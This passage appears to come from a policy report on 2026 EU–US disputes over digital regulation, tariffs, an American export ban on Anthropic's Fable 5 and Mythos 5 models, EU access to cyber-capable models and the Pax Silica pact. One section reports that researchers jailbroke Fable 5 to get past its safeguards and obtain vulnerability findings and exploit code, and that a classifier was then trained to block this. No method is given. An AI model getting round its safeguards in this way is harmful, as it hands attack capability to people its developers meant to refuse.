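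The cases against the EU that USTR (2026) decided in November are about manufacturing. According to Feng, USTR accused the EU of using large-scale export finance to promote production and exports. USTR proposed a 15 per cent tariff on European goods, the Turnberry maximum. Reuters' *US proposes tariffs over excess production* (2026) reports that Greer told CNBC the proposals kept to the agreed limits. This may explain why the digital case has not advanced. Tariffs over the DMA would probably have to come on top of the 15 per cent, and Washington would then be breaking a deal that also benefits it.

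### The cost of one percentage point

The EU exported about €532 billion worth of goods to the United States in 2024. If American customs officers charged one extra percentage point on all of it, and trade did not shrink, the additional duty would be:

€532 billion × 0.01 = €5.32 billion a year

This is about six times the Google fine. A tariff of 0.17 percentage points would raise as much in a year as the one-time fine.

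The figure overstates what Europeans would lose, because American importers initially pay the duty and pass some of it on to their customers. The United States also exempts some goods. But if European exporters bore only a quarter of the cost, they would still lose €1.3 billion a year, more than Google's one-time payment.

Yan Guangpu, an anti-dumping specialist quoted by Feng, points out that a Section 301 tariff may hurt European exporters with no direct connection to technology. Those exporters then have a reason to lobby their own governments against enforcing the DMA, which is probably the point of the threat.

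The fine of about $1 billion was small for Google. Its parent company, Alphabet, had revenue of $403 billion in the previous year, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer, so the fine was about 0.25 per cent of revenue, while the DMA allows up to 10 per cent. The Commission may have kept the amount low to avoid provoking Trump, but it also has to consider how serious the infringement was and how long it lasted, and outsiders cannot tell how much each consideration affected the amount.

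The Commission may still have good reason to keep the fine, even if doing so brings the tariff. It fined Google to change how the company treats rivals, which could benefit European consumers and businesses by much more or much less than €890 million. And if the threat of one percentage point of tariff were enough to cancel a DMA decision, Washington could learn to use the same method against any EU law, including the AI Act.

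### Whether the DMA discriminates

ITIF, which considers the DMA discriminatory, wants a broader Section 301 case than the 2019 one, which covered only taxes. In June it still saw such a case as a fallback if Greer's talks with the Commission failed. It cites as a model South Korea's recent trade deal with Washington, which includes a commitment not to discriminate against American companies in digital services policy.

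Euronews reports that Ribera and Virkkunen answered the charge of discrimination in a letter to the US Congress, saying the law applies to companies wherever they are based. After the December 2025 threat, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier repeated that the rules apply "equally and fairly to all companies operating in the EU", according to LexisNexis. When the Commission fined Google, Ribera defended the law on competition grounds, saying the best products should succeed because they are better, "not because they're owned by the company running the search engine".

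ITIF is right that American companies bear most of the DMA's burden, but American companies also receive many of its benefits, which makes it harder to describe the law as an attack on American business. LexisNexis reports that Luther Lowe, head of public policy at the American startup investor Y Combinator, said the DMA helps American firms gain market share and called USTR's December statement a betrayal of "little tech".

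The actions that Greer called forced technology transfer appear to result from two proceedings that the Commission opened in January 2026. One was about giving rival AI assistants the same access to Android phones as Google's own assistant, Gemini. The other was about which search data Google must share with competitors, and whether those competitors include AI chatbots. These requirements would hurt Google, which would have to share things it spent years and a great deal of money building. Kent Walker, its president of global affairs, also says the DMA forces the company to "dismantle safety protections on Google Play". But OpenAI and other American developers are among the obvious candidates to use the access to Android and the search data.

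If USTR investigates, the EU could face tariffs even if the Commission proves that the DMA treats all nationalities alike. Section 301 also covers "unreasonable" practices, which can be unfair without breaking any international rule. USTR used that standard in its November finding on excess capacity.

### The Anti-Coercion Instrument

The EU has had a law against this kind of pressure, the Anti-Coercion Instrument, since December 2023. It applies when a foreign government uses or threatens trade or investment measures to make the EU or a member state adopt, change or drop a policy. The law was a response to China blocking Lithuanian goods in 2021 because of a Taiwanese office in Vilnius.

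The Commission first examines the case, normally within four months. It can then ask the member states to declare that coercion is taking place, which requires a qualified majority of at least 15 of the 27 countries that together have at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. The EU then tries to negotiate an end to the pressure. If this fails, the Commission can propose countermeasures, which a qualified majority of governments can block.

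Besides imposing tariffs, the EU could respond by keeping American companies out of public contracts, restricting their services or investments, or limiting the protection of their intellectual property. These options matter because the United States sells more services to Europe than it buys from Europe.

Lutnick's steel offer fits the definition closely, because he openly made tariff relief depend on the EU changing how it enforces its laws. US lawyers could argue that the steel duties already existed and had another purpose, and that declining to lower a tariff differs from imposing one. The June 2026 threats over digital taxes would be an easier case, because Trump specified both the policy he opposed and the punishment for it.

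Even so, the EU does not appear to have used the instrument against the United States. It came closest in January 2026, when Trump threatened tariffs on eight European countries to obtain Greenland and Macron called for using the instrument. Trump dropped the threat within days. The Greenland threat, which was unrelated to digital law, drew a stronger European reaction than any of the threats over digital rules had.

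European governments have several reasons to avoid escalation. Countries that export a lot to America, such as Germany, Ireland and Italy, have more to lose from it. Europe also relies on American weapons and intelligence to help Ukraine, and on American chips and cloud services to run its economy. Since Trump has not carried out most of his digital threats, governments that want to avoid a confrontation can argue for waiting.

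The EU also has milder options. In 2025 it prepared tariffs on €93 billion of American goods, then suspended them after the Turnberry deal. When Parliament approved the EU's side of the deal, it secured safeguard clauses in case Washington broke its commitments, according to the Greek news report *Κομισιόν προς ΗΠΑ* (Gaveas, 2026). The clauses let the EU defend the 15 per cent tariff limit without first formally finding that its main ally has used coercion.

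### Steel again, and a European digital levy

In October 2026 the United States repeated that it would not lower tariffs on European steel and a range of other goods unless the EU softened its enforcement of the DMA, the same bargain it had offered during Lutnick's visit almost a year earlier. Penfrat (2026), a digital rights campaigner, quoted a Politico report in which two people with knowledge of the matter said that the Commission had passed the message to the member states. The Commission declined to comment. Euronews' *Will the EU stand firm as US tariff tensions escalate?* (2026) reported that steel and aluminium duties were still as high as 50 per cent on 1 December.

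European leaders were meanwhile considering a digital tax, which Trump had specifically warned against. On 21 November António Costa, president of the European Council, where national leaders meet, presented a draft of the EU's next long-term budget. It cut the Commission's original plan by €204 billion and included a tax on the world's biggest digital companies, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *EU proposes tax on Big Tech, 200 billion euro cuts*. After the leaders met on 26 November, von der Leyen said the tax had "broad support", The Brussels Times' *EU budget talks eye digital tax amid Ukraine aid and tough cuts* (2026) reports.

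The draft would impose a 3 per cent levy on companies' turnover from digital advertising and similar services. It would apply to companies with at least €50 million of such turnover in the EU and more than €750 million worldwide, according to EconoTimes' *EU Budget Talks Revive Proposed 3% Digital Levy for 2028-2034*. A company with €10 billion of taxable turnover would owe €300 million a year, so in three years it would pay about as much as the Google fine.

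A 2018 proposal with the same rate and thresholds failed because a few member states objected. The same could happen again, since EU tax law needs unanimity. Negotiators do not expect to discuss the detailed directive until 2027. In October the EU was still considering a tax on all large companies, to avoid singling out American ones and angering the White House, according to a headline in the Chinese outlet that publishes Feng.

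By late November, leaders had become open to a possible fight with Trump over the tax, according to Raw Story's *'Tide is turning'* (2026), which summarises a Politico report. The article also notes Macron's reminder that France had backed such a levy since 2018. One likely reason for the change is that they need the money, because Costa's draft had already upset both the governments that want a smaller budget and those that want a larger one. Another is that Trump looked weaker. His party had lost the midterm elections, and *New Section 301 tariffs target China, EU and 12 other trade partners* (Almazora, 2026) notes that federal courts had cut down his tariff programme twice that year.

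The leaders met one day after USTR proposed its tariffs over excess capacity. Bernd Lange, who chairs the European Parliament's trade committee, called the American findings absurd and accused Trump of evading the Supreme Court, Feng reports. The Commission denied that Europe was a source of structural overcapacity, but said it would study the findings. If Washington decides to treat the digital levy as it has treated national taxes, it could easily start with the investigation that Trump announced in July.

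### AI risk in a trade dispute

The AI Act is almost absent from these demands. Trump's August 2025 threat was about taxes and platforms, Lutnick and Greer complained in Brussels about the DMA and similar rules, and Greer named only the DMA in his July 2026 statement. Steptoe also identifies the DMA and the DSA as the laws that concern Washington most. The April 2025 letter from the US Mission to the EU opposing the Code of Practice was an exception, but no public tariff threat accompanied it.

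This could mean that American trade officials do not much mind the rules for frontier models, or that the rules have not yet cost an American company anything. The second explanation fits the record better, because the angriest threats have followed fines on Google in September 2025, X that December and Google again in July 2026. The Commission could not fine anyone under the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models until August 2026. If it ever fines OpenAI or Anthropic, the AI Act will probably draw similar threats.

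The same few officials handle both the trade dispute and AI policy. Eunews (2025) reports that in November 2025 the American visitors put their terms for steel to Virkkunen as well as to Šefčovič, less than a week after Virkkunen had presented the Digital Omnibus. She is responsible for the AI Office and shares responsibility for the DMA with Ribera. Lutnick runs the Commerce Department, which collects evidence for the steel tariffs and includes CAISI, the American body that tests frontier models.

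One advantage of this arrangement is that officials who bargain over steel already know each other and have a reason to keep meeting, so they don't have to establish contact before discussing joint testing of dangerous models. But each side has grounds to suspect the other's motives. American officials may wonder whether a European request for information about a model will lead to a fine, and Europeans may suspect that Washington will demand a concession on the DMA in return for cooperation on safety.

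Greer's phrase "forced technology transfer" could cause particular trouble for the AI Office. He used it about Android and search, but the office can demand documents about a frontier model and evaluate the model itself. A company that wanted to resist could use the same argument to portray safety testing as another attempt to obtain American technology.

There is no good evidence that Washington has made talks about AI risk conditional on EU concessions over the DMA or digital taxes. Greer's demand for a "ceasefire" applied to trade. If American officials extended it to AI, the EU would have to stop enforcing its laws before it could discuss the dangers that some of those laws address. The EU would find that hard to accept, because much of what it knows about American frontier models comes from its power to request information from their developers.

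## The June 2026 export ban on Anthropic's models

In June 2026 the Trump administration restricted two American AI models because it considered them dangerous. Europeans lost access along with everyone else, but EU regulation had nothing to do with the decision. The episode therefore gives a better idea of how Washington treats its allies over AI risk itself than the disputes over fines and taxes do.

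### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 was for the general public and had safeguards that blocked many requests related to hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, so Anthropic gave it only to members of Project Glasswing, a programme in which selected organisations use the model to find and fix flaws in important software before attackers find them.

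On the afternoon of Friday 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationalities, so it shut off both models for everyone, while its older models kept working.

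Lutnick wrote that officials feared military intelligence in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The government had learned that Amazon researchers could jailbreak Fable 5, bypassing its safeguards to make it identify software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic meeting with White House to resolve Mythos and Fable AI restrictions* (2026) gave a different reason, a suspicion that a group linked to China had accessed Mythos 5.

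Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was minor. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it reported that every model it tried, including much weaker ones and China's Kimi K2.7, could produce the same demonstration. The company had an obvious interest in saying so. But Christakis's *The Anthropic episode* cites a New York Times report that some of the officials involved later considered the document behind the alarm misleading, partly because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the same capabilities.

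Anthropic's engineers began negotiating at the Commerce Department the following Monday. By then more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts had asked the government to lift the restrictions. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and says it blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the government first let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June.

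| Date | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Public release | Selected Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | Shut off for all customers | Shut off for all customers |
| 26 June | Still shut off | Approved American organisations |
| 1 July | Available worldwide again | Approved American organisations, with foreign partners still waiting |

In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and address them, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). Lutnick reserved the right to require a licence again if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026).

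Anthropic also promised government testers early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with staff and computing power to help them. Much of this resembles what the AI Act requires of companies like Anthropic, but the US government obtained these commitments from a single company, by private letter, in under three weeks.

### A safety measure or a punishment

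Théodore Christakis, a law professor at the University of Grenoble Alpes, argues that the ban was a disputed act of AI safety enforcement carried out with the wrong legal tool. The administration reportedly first asked Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily for all users. When the company refused, officials had no clear power to stop Americans from using an American product. They could use export controls, which treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner as an export even if the foreigner is in California. Christakis attributes the order's focus on foreigners to this feature of export law.

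Even Lutnick's legal power to ban the exports was doubtful. He relied on a 2018 law on emerging technologies that his department had never used in this way, and specialists told Reuters that the export rules do not control remote use, which is how customers normally use a model. Distinguishing users by nationality also made little sense as a security measure because, as Christakis points out, the order covered a French engineer protecting a hospital but not an American criminal.

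Critics suspected that the administration wanted to punish Anthropic. The company had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had labelled it a supply-chain risk. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, could not tell whether the order was a legal attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about national security (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). The feud may have made officials less patient, but it is probably not the whole explanation, because in late June OpenAI, which was on better terms with the White House, also limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

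None of these explanations involves a European law. Lutnick said the order was meant to keep dangerous AI from America's adversaries, which Vance had promised to do in his Paris speech.

### No warning for Brussels, no exemption for London

Washington does not appear to have consulted or warned the EU. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Congress in July that other departments had not reviewed the letter, according to S&P Global (2026). He said this type of letter, unlike an export licence, does not need formal approval from the State Department. American diplomats, who would normally explain such a decision to allies, therefore had no formal part in making it.

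The European reaction also suggests surprise. Two days after the order, the Commission was still working out its practical effects, according to Reuters' *EU Commission looking at practical consequences of Anthropic decision, spokesperson says*. The French AI and Digital Council's *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) says the suspension came "without prior notice", and Christakis criticises Washington for not at least notifying its allies. Kessler told Congress that CAISI was the part of the Commerce Department that assesses such models. CAISI had opened a technical dialogue with the EU's AI Office in 2024, so American officials had an obvious channel for a warning.

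Britain had better access than the EU before the ban. Its AI Security Institute tested Mythos before any EU body could and helped test Fable 5's safeguards before release, but this did not protect British users from the ban. The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* reports that Keir Starmer's government spent the weekend after the order asking for an exemption, and that a source close to Trump told The Telegraph there was "zero chance". One anonymous source is weak evidence for the exact answer, but neither Britain nor any other ally got an exemption.

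Britain fared no better than the EU under the ban, which is hard to reconcile with the view that European regulation explains Washington's behaviour. Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act, and it had joined the United States in refusing to sign the Paris statement. If dislike of EU rules had shaped the ban, Britain should have been treated better than the EU.

The G7 summit in Evian, France, began three days after the order. Leaders there discussed giving "trusted partners" access to advanced American models. The partners could be countries or companies, according to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026). Such a scheme might have spared Europe another sudden loss of access, but Washington would presumably have chosen the partners.

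### The European response

The Commission initially said that such measures should not discriminate against partners. On 15 June Henna Virkkunen, the EU's digital chief, said that Europe was "an economic opportunity, not a security risk", and asked for cooperation on powerful new models. She also said that the ban showed why Europe needed technological sovereignty, according to Xinhua's *EU official says Europe not security risk after US AI access cut* (2026). The EU had already launched an initiative to reduce its dependence on foreign technology earlier that month, as Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) notes. The ban gave supporters of this existing policy a new argument.

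National politicians were angrier. In France, Jean-Luc Mélenchon on the left spoke of a "digital colony" of the United States, and Jordan Bardella on the far right urged support for Mistral. Gabriel Attal, a centrist presidential candidate, compared the shutdown to Iran's blockade of the Strait of Hormuz, according to *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (Shamir, 2026).

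Ursula von der Leyen took a much softer line at Evian on 17 June, at a lunch with Trump, the other G7 leaders and the heads of the main AI companies. Reuters reported that she called for a strong partnership, compared AI testing to aviation safety and praised American moves to make AI companies act responsibly when they release powerful models. She was endorsing the American aim five days after its consequences had reached EU citizens. She also said it was in the "mutual interest" that Europeans could safely use the best models.

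The EU deliberately avoided a fuss, according to Politico's *West plays nice on AI in bid to shut out China* (2026). Arthur Mensch, the head of Mistral, said after the lunch that it had not addressed the suspension "head-on". Participants mentioned China several times, and Macron talked about a platform where democracies could set standards for frontier models.

Von der Leyen's approach made sense for an ally that wanted the models back. A public quarrel might have prolonged the ban, and the EU could hardly object in principle to a government stopping a model it considered unsafe, because the AI Act gives the Commission a similar power. But Beijing would have had little reason to see her as neutral. She was seeking a closer partnership with Washington at a lunch about keeping China behind, and the EU joined the American-led Pax Silica the same month.

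EU officials kept pressing the matter more quietly. One discussed the ban in Washington the following week, and Virkkunen said she had raised it with the administration herself, according to PYMNTS's *EU and White House Met on Anthropic Access Following Ban*. On 24 June Roberto Viola, who runs the Commission's digital department, presented technological sovereignty as a way to cooperate with America, not break with it. But he warned that limits on frontier models could make Europe more defensive by feeding fears that outsiders could have critical technology "switched on and off", according to Dinzeo's *EU tech head pitches digital sovereignty as allied interdependence, not US break* (2026).

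The ban did little immediate damage. Afek Shamir, an analyst at the research institute RAND Europe, points out that Europeans could still use GPT-5.5 and other capable models, and that few European public services relied on American AI. Cybersecurity was the main exception, because a defender with a weaker model may miss flaws that an attacker with a stronger one can find. Aura Salla, a member of the European Parliament, argued that Europe was "better off without these models", but Shamir and Christakis both think that giving up the models would leave European defenders worse off.

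Europe can reasonably fear another cut-off, even if nobody aimed this one at Europe, because Lutnick kept the power to repeat it. European researchers disagree about the remedy, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*. Some want heavy joint investment in European AI, while others think Europe cannot compete and should secure access through contracts and trade policy. An ordinary contract would not have helped in June, since Anthropic had to obey the order whatever it had promised its customers. Shamir suggests attracting American AI companies to European data centres so that a future ban would cost them more. That could make Washington hesitate, but the companies would still be subject to American law wherever their servers were.

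### ENISA's wait for Mythos

The EU had been trying to obtain Mythos for its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, since well before the ban. Anthropic revealed the model's hacking abilities in April and shared it mainly with American organisations. In May, 30 members of the European Parliament wrote to Virkkunen asking for ENISA to get access, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. Anthropic declined an invitation to a parliamentary hearing, citing short notice. Meanwhile, OpenAI offered the Commission access to one of its new models, IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reports.

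After a meeting in San Francisco on 29 May, Anthropic invited the Commission to arrange access for ENISA. Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model* reports that the EU first had to create a secure way to use the model, and that an ENISA official confirmed the agency did not yet have active access. The two sides were also discussing how much access Anthropic would have to EU systems, according to heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos*.

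The ban interrupted negotiations over ENISA's access to Mythos, which the agency did not yet have. On 1 July the Commission confirmed that the offer had "not yet concretely materialized in effective access", according to MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026). The Commission's description is more reliable than accounts that list ENISA among the organisations that lost Mythos on 12 June, including The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026).

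On 10 September, 104 days after the San Francisco meeting, the Commission announced that ENISA had Mythos 5 and was testing it. The ban was in force for only 18 of those days, but its effects lasted longer because Anthropic was still coordinating with the US government over foreign partners when the controls ended. Unsettled terms probably caused much of the remaining delay. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and ENISA had it within about a week, so American policy did not always keep powerful models from the EU for months.

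ENISA can also use OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber, according to *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model* (Newman, 2026). Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* reports that ENISA can use Mythos 5 only for defence and did not have the newer Mythos 5.1 in September. Britain's institute did not get Mythos 5.1 for testing before release either, although similar American bodies did, according to the Financial Times report cited in ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

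The AI Office's position is less clear. OpenAI made its offer in May to the Commission, which the office is part of, but the Commission does not seem to have announced that the office's staff can test Mythos themselves. ENISA's work is only a partial substitute. By using a model to find holes in European software, the agency will learn a lot about the model's hacking skills, but it may learn little about whether the model could help build a biological weapon or escape human control. The Commission plans to have a secure testing platform, built with its research service, ready by the end of 2026.

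### What a broker would have to know

The argument over the jailbreak shows why a broker needs its own knowledge of frontier models. American officials considered the bypass dangerous, while Anthropic considered it routine and said that a Chinese model could do the same. A European expert trying to help Washington and Beijing discuss the risk would have needed to know who was right, and could have tested this by comparing Fable 5 and Kimi K2.7 on the same tasks. Keeping Fable 5 from China would achieve little if Kimi did equally well, but the American fear would be more justified if Kimi did much worse.

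Kimi was freely available to European testers, but they could not run Fable 5 from 12 June to the end of the month. A broker that cannot test one side's models can only repeat what that side says about them, and the other side has good reason to distrust it. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) argues that keeping models from allied governments and safety institutes weakens the evidence and trust that countries would need to handle a shared crisis.

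The AI Act could supply some of this knowledge. The Next Web presents ENISA's access as an early example of the act at work and credits Article 55. That article actually sets out the duties of companies whose models carry systemic risk, and ENISA obtained Mythos by agreement. The Commission's investigative powers are in Articles 91 and 92. They work in this order:

1. The AI Office asks a company for documents or other information, and must state its purpose and set a deadline.
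2. If the answers are not enough to judge whether the company is obeying the law, the office can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. It can also start an evaluation to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from its scientific panel.
3. For the evaluation it can demand access to the model through an API (a connection that lets other software use the model) or by other technical means, including access to the source code.
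4. If the company refuses, the Commission can fine it.

On paper, these powers go well beyond what ENISA negotiated. The Commission could not use them in June because they did not become enforceable until 2 August. Since then, the AI Office has begun with written questions.

The act also applies only to models on the EU market. In early July, when only approved American organisations had Mythos 5, Anthropic could have argued that the Commission had no authority over it. The Commission might have answered that Fable 5, which was on sale in Europe, was the same model with more safeguards. Nobody appears to have tested either argument.

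A new American export order would be a bigger obstacle. In his June letter, Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for disobedience. If he reimposed the controls and the AI Office then demanded access, Anthropic would have to break either American or European law, and would very probably risk the European fine. The Commission is therefore least able to evaluate American models when Washington considers them most dangerous, which is also when an independent European assessment would be most useful to a broker. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* proposes a transatlantic working group to settle disputes over AI export controls, since no such forum exists.

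The AI Act requires the Commission to protect trade secrets and security interests, and allows it to share confidential information with foreign regulators only under agreements that protect that information. The Commission therefore could not give Beijing the results of a test on Mythos. If the AI Office had enough specialists to run the tests, the Commission could still use the results privately to recognise an exaggerated claim or to propose a limit that engineers could check.

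## The EU and Pax Silica, the American AI supply-chain pact

In June 2026, while Washington was still barring Europeans from Anthropic's newest models, the EU joined Pax Silica, an American-led pact whose members say they will try to give one another access to AI technology. The EU had stayed out for six months, and in that time the American official in charge spoke of differences over software and AI. If European law was the obstacle, something should have changed by the time the EU joined.

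### The declaration

An advanced AI model depends on a long chain of suppliers. Refiners process minerals, a few companies make the machines that print chips, others make the chips, and data centres need a great deal of electricity to run the chips. China controls important links in this chain, especially the processing of rare earths. The State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 so that friendly countries could secure the chain together.

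Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, leads the pact. At the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank in Washington, he described it as part of an AI race. He wanted American-led systems to become "the global default" and said that opponents were using dependency "as a leash".

Governments that sign the *Pax Silica Declaration*, a text of about 500 words, say that they will:

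- work together on every layer of the supply chain, from minerals and energy to "frontier foundation models"
- reduce excessive dependencies and find reliable suppliers that follow fair market practices
- try to give trusted partners access to "the full stack" of AI technology
- coordinate against overcapacity and dumping
- cooperate on enforcing their "respective policies" to protect sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure
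- build trusted networks, including fibre-optic cables and data centres

The commitments are weak. Governments "encourage", "endeavor" and "intend", and the Commission confirmed that the declaration is not legally binding, according to Tao (2026), in *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence*, a report in China's Global Times. The word "respective" also lets each government keep its own policies. No signatory promises to stop particular exports to China or to change its laws on platforms, competition or AI. The Commission therefore did not break any promise when it fined Google €890 million about a month after joining.

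Pax Silica barely addresses AI risk. The signatories agree that trustworthy systems are essential to their security, but they do not commit to testing models, reporting incidents or sharing safety research.

The December 2025 version, reprinted in NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential*, also included a paragraph recalling Trump's call for the United States to lead "a new era of international economic diplomacy". A copy on the Lithuanian government's website lacks that paragraph. Removing it would have made the text easier for Europeans to sign, though it is not clear who asked for the change.

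The pact also has little public money behind it so far. In March 2026 the State Department said it intended to put $250 million of foreign aid into a Pax Silica fund, but Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish how much it had committed or spent. An advanced chip factory can cost $20 billion, 80 times as much. The most concrete project is a system for checking cargo, starting in Panama. It would combine manifests, customs declarations and shipping records, use AI to estimate each shipment's risk, and let approved goods through faster.

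Seven countries signed at the launch on 12 December 2025: the United States, Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore and South Korea. The Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates attended without signing, according to Particle.news' *U.S. and Partners Sign Pax Silica to Build Trusted AI Supply Chains*. The Emirates and Qatar joined in January, according to Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026). The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed* counts eleven original signatories, probably including some countries that joined later.

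### Why the EU was missing

EU officials attended the launch but did not sign either. In January 2026 Helberg spoke of "real material policy and philosophical differences" with the EU over advanced technology, particularly software and AI, according to the research-policy news service Science|Business. Julia Hess, a researcher at the Berlin think tank Interface, took this to mean that Washington was pressing the EU to relax its rules in order to qualify.

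The membership list is strong evidence that countries don't have to soften their digital rules to join Pax Silica. Greece, Finland and Sweden were all members by the start of June, according to Euronews' *The EU is set to join US-led chip alliance 'Pax Silica'* (2026), and the AI Act, the DSA and the DMA apply in all three. South Korea, a founding member, has a broad AI law of its own. Hess's reading was still reasonable at the time, because Lutnick had tied steel tariffs to softer digital rules two months earlier and a similar bargain over Pax Silica was plausible.

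Washington might have been willing to admit countries bound by EU law but not the Commission, which enforces it. That would explain why the EU was excluded in the winter, but not why it was admitted in June with all three laws in force. The Digital Omnibus did not change the duties for frontier models, which are the most relevant to a dispute over advanced AI.

The EU had its own reasons to hold back. In January Trump threatened tariffs on European countries to obtain Greenland, while Helberg said that members must be "fundamentally aligned with the United States on broader geopolitical issues". EU leaders could hardly agree to that while defending Danish territory. Cole Donovan, a former American science diplomat, told Science|Business that the pact's "imperial-coded language" also gave Europeans reason to be cautious. By late May, Euronews described a debate in Brussels about whether to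 join, which suggests that the EU could have joined sooner if it had decided to.

American officials may also have found single states more useful than the EU as a whole. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. The Dutch government, not the Commission, decides on its export licences, so if the United States wanted to control those machines, it needed Dutch cooperation more than the EU's. It had invited the Dutch to the launch and then admitted three other member states one at a time.

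Yet the Netherlands stayed out until June as well, although Washington had strong reasons to want it in. A preference for dealing with individual states cannot explain that. Helberg also said he wanted Europe "to have a seat at the AI table".

Neither side has explained the EU's absence. When Science|Business asked the State Department whether the US had excluded EU states, officials pointed to Helberg's earlier remarks, and the Commission did not respond on the record. European caution, made worse by the dispute over Greenland, is the explanation that best fits the timing. EU digital regulation irritated Washington but seems unlikely to have been the barrier, since the EU later joined without repealing any of it.

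### The turn of June 2026

Early in June the Commission adopted its Technological Sovereignty Package, a set of plans to reduce Europe's dependence on foreign technology. It included the Chips Act 2.0, a proposal to make semiconductor supply more resilient. The first Chips Act, from 2023, aimed to raise Europe's share of world chip production to 20 per cent by 2030, a target the EU's auditors consider very unlikely to be met. Brussels is also planning up to seven AI gigafactories, which are very large data centres for training models. It expects to choose consortia in early 2027 to build them, according to EconoTimes' *EU Joins U.S.-Led Pax Silica* (2026).

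Ambassador Puzder objected to these plans and, as Dawn reported that month, warned the EU to side with the United States in an "AI war" with China. So he wanted Europe both to take America's side, which would leave it no room to act as a broker, and to keep depending on American technology.

The European Commission saw no need to choose between American partnership and sovereignty. Its *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) argued that international cooperation would contribute to the EU's technological sovereignty. This is plausible for chips, since Europe cannot make everything it needs and its gigafactories will probably run on American processors for years. France was unconvinced and described Pax Silica as an attempt to "colonize Europe", according to a Euronews report that Tao cites.

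The export ban strengthened the French case, since it cast doubt on the pact's promise of access for trusted partners. Regnier, the Commission spokesman, told Euronews that he "would challenge you to find a more trusted partner than Europe". The EU signed anyway. Staying out would not have restored access to the models, and membership at least gave European officials an American promise they could cite.

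The EU most likely signed Pax Silica on 23 June, and certainly before the 26th, though reports differ on the date. Startmag's *All about Pax Silica, the American anti-China alliance for artificial intelligence* places the signing at a summit in Washington on Tuesday 23 June. Helberg told the Financial Times that the EU had joined, in a story that Tao dates to 24 June. The Commission announced the signing on 25 June without saying when it took place, and later accounts that give the 25th probably repeat the date of that announcement. Germany and the Netherlands joined the same week.

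On 25 June, 35 countries also signed a separate declaration on "AI opportunity", according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026). It is unclear whether the EU was one of them. Helberg said governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction", much as Vance had argued in Paris. But he also said the administration viewed AI's dangers "in a practical way", as a matter of cybersecurity and threats to critical infrastructure, and had therefore managed the release of the most advanced models carefully. This view is much narrower than the AI Act's idea of systemic risk, but it overlaps with what ENISA was trying to study.

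### The one-page partnership

In June, Bloomberg reported on a one-page American draft for an AI partnership, which offered a more direct route to talks about frontier AI. The draft does not seem to have become an agreement, as neither government appeared to have announced a signed version by early December.

The closest thing to a follow-up was a set of preparatory talks. An EU delegation was in the United States at the beginning of July to discuss the scope, frequency and level of a future technology dialogue, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026). The two sides expected to cover frontier models, chip supply chains and cybersecurity. It is unclear whether the talks grew out of the draft.

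Regnier set one condition for the dialogue: "our sovereign legislation is not up for negotiation." Ribera had said almost the same about the digital rules when Lutnick made his steel offer. This time, the Americans received the delegation despite the condition. The two sides were evidently willing to plan talks on frontier AI while disagreeing about the law, though they had got only as far as the agenda. The new dialogue would partly replace their pre-2025 contacts.

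### The San Francisco Declaration

In November Washington tried to turn Pax Silica into a wider pact on economic security. On 12 November, three days before the signing, Euronews reported that EU countries were worried about vague definitions, the word "superintelligence" and their freedom to regulate (*Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance*, 2026).

| | Pax Silica Declaration | San Francisco Declaration |
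|---|---|---|
| First signed | 12 December 2025 | 15 November 2026 |
| First signatories | Seven countries | Ten countries |
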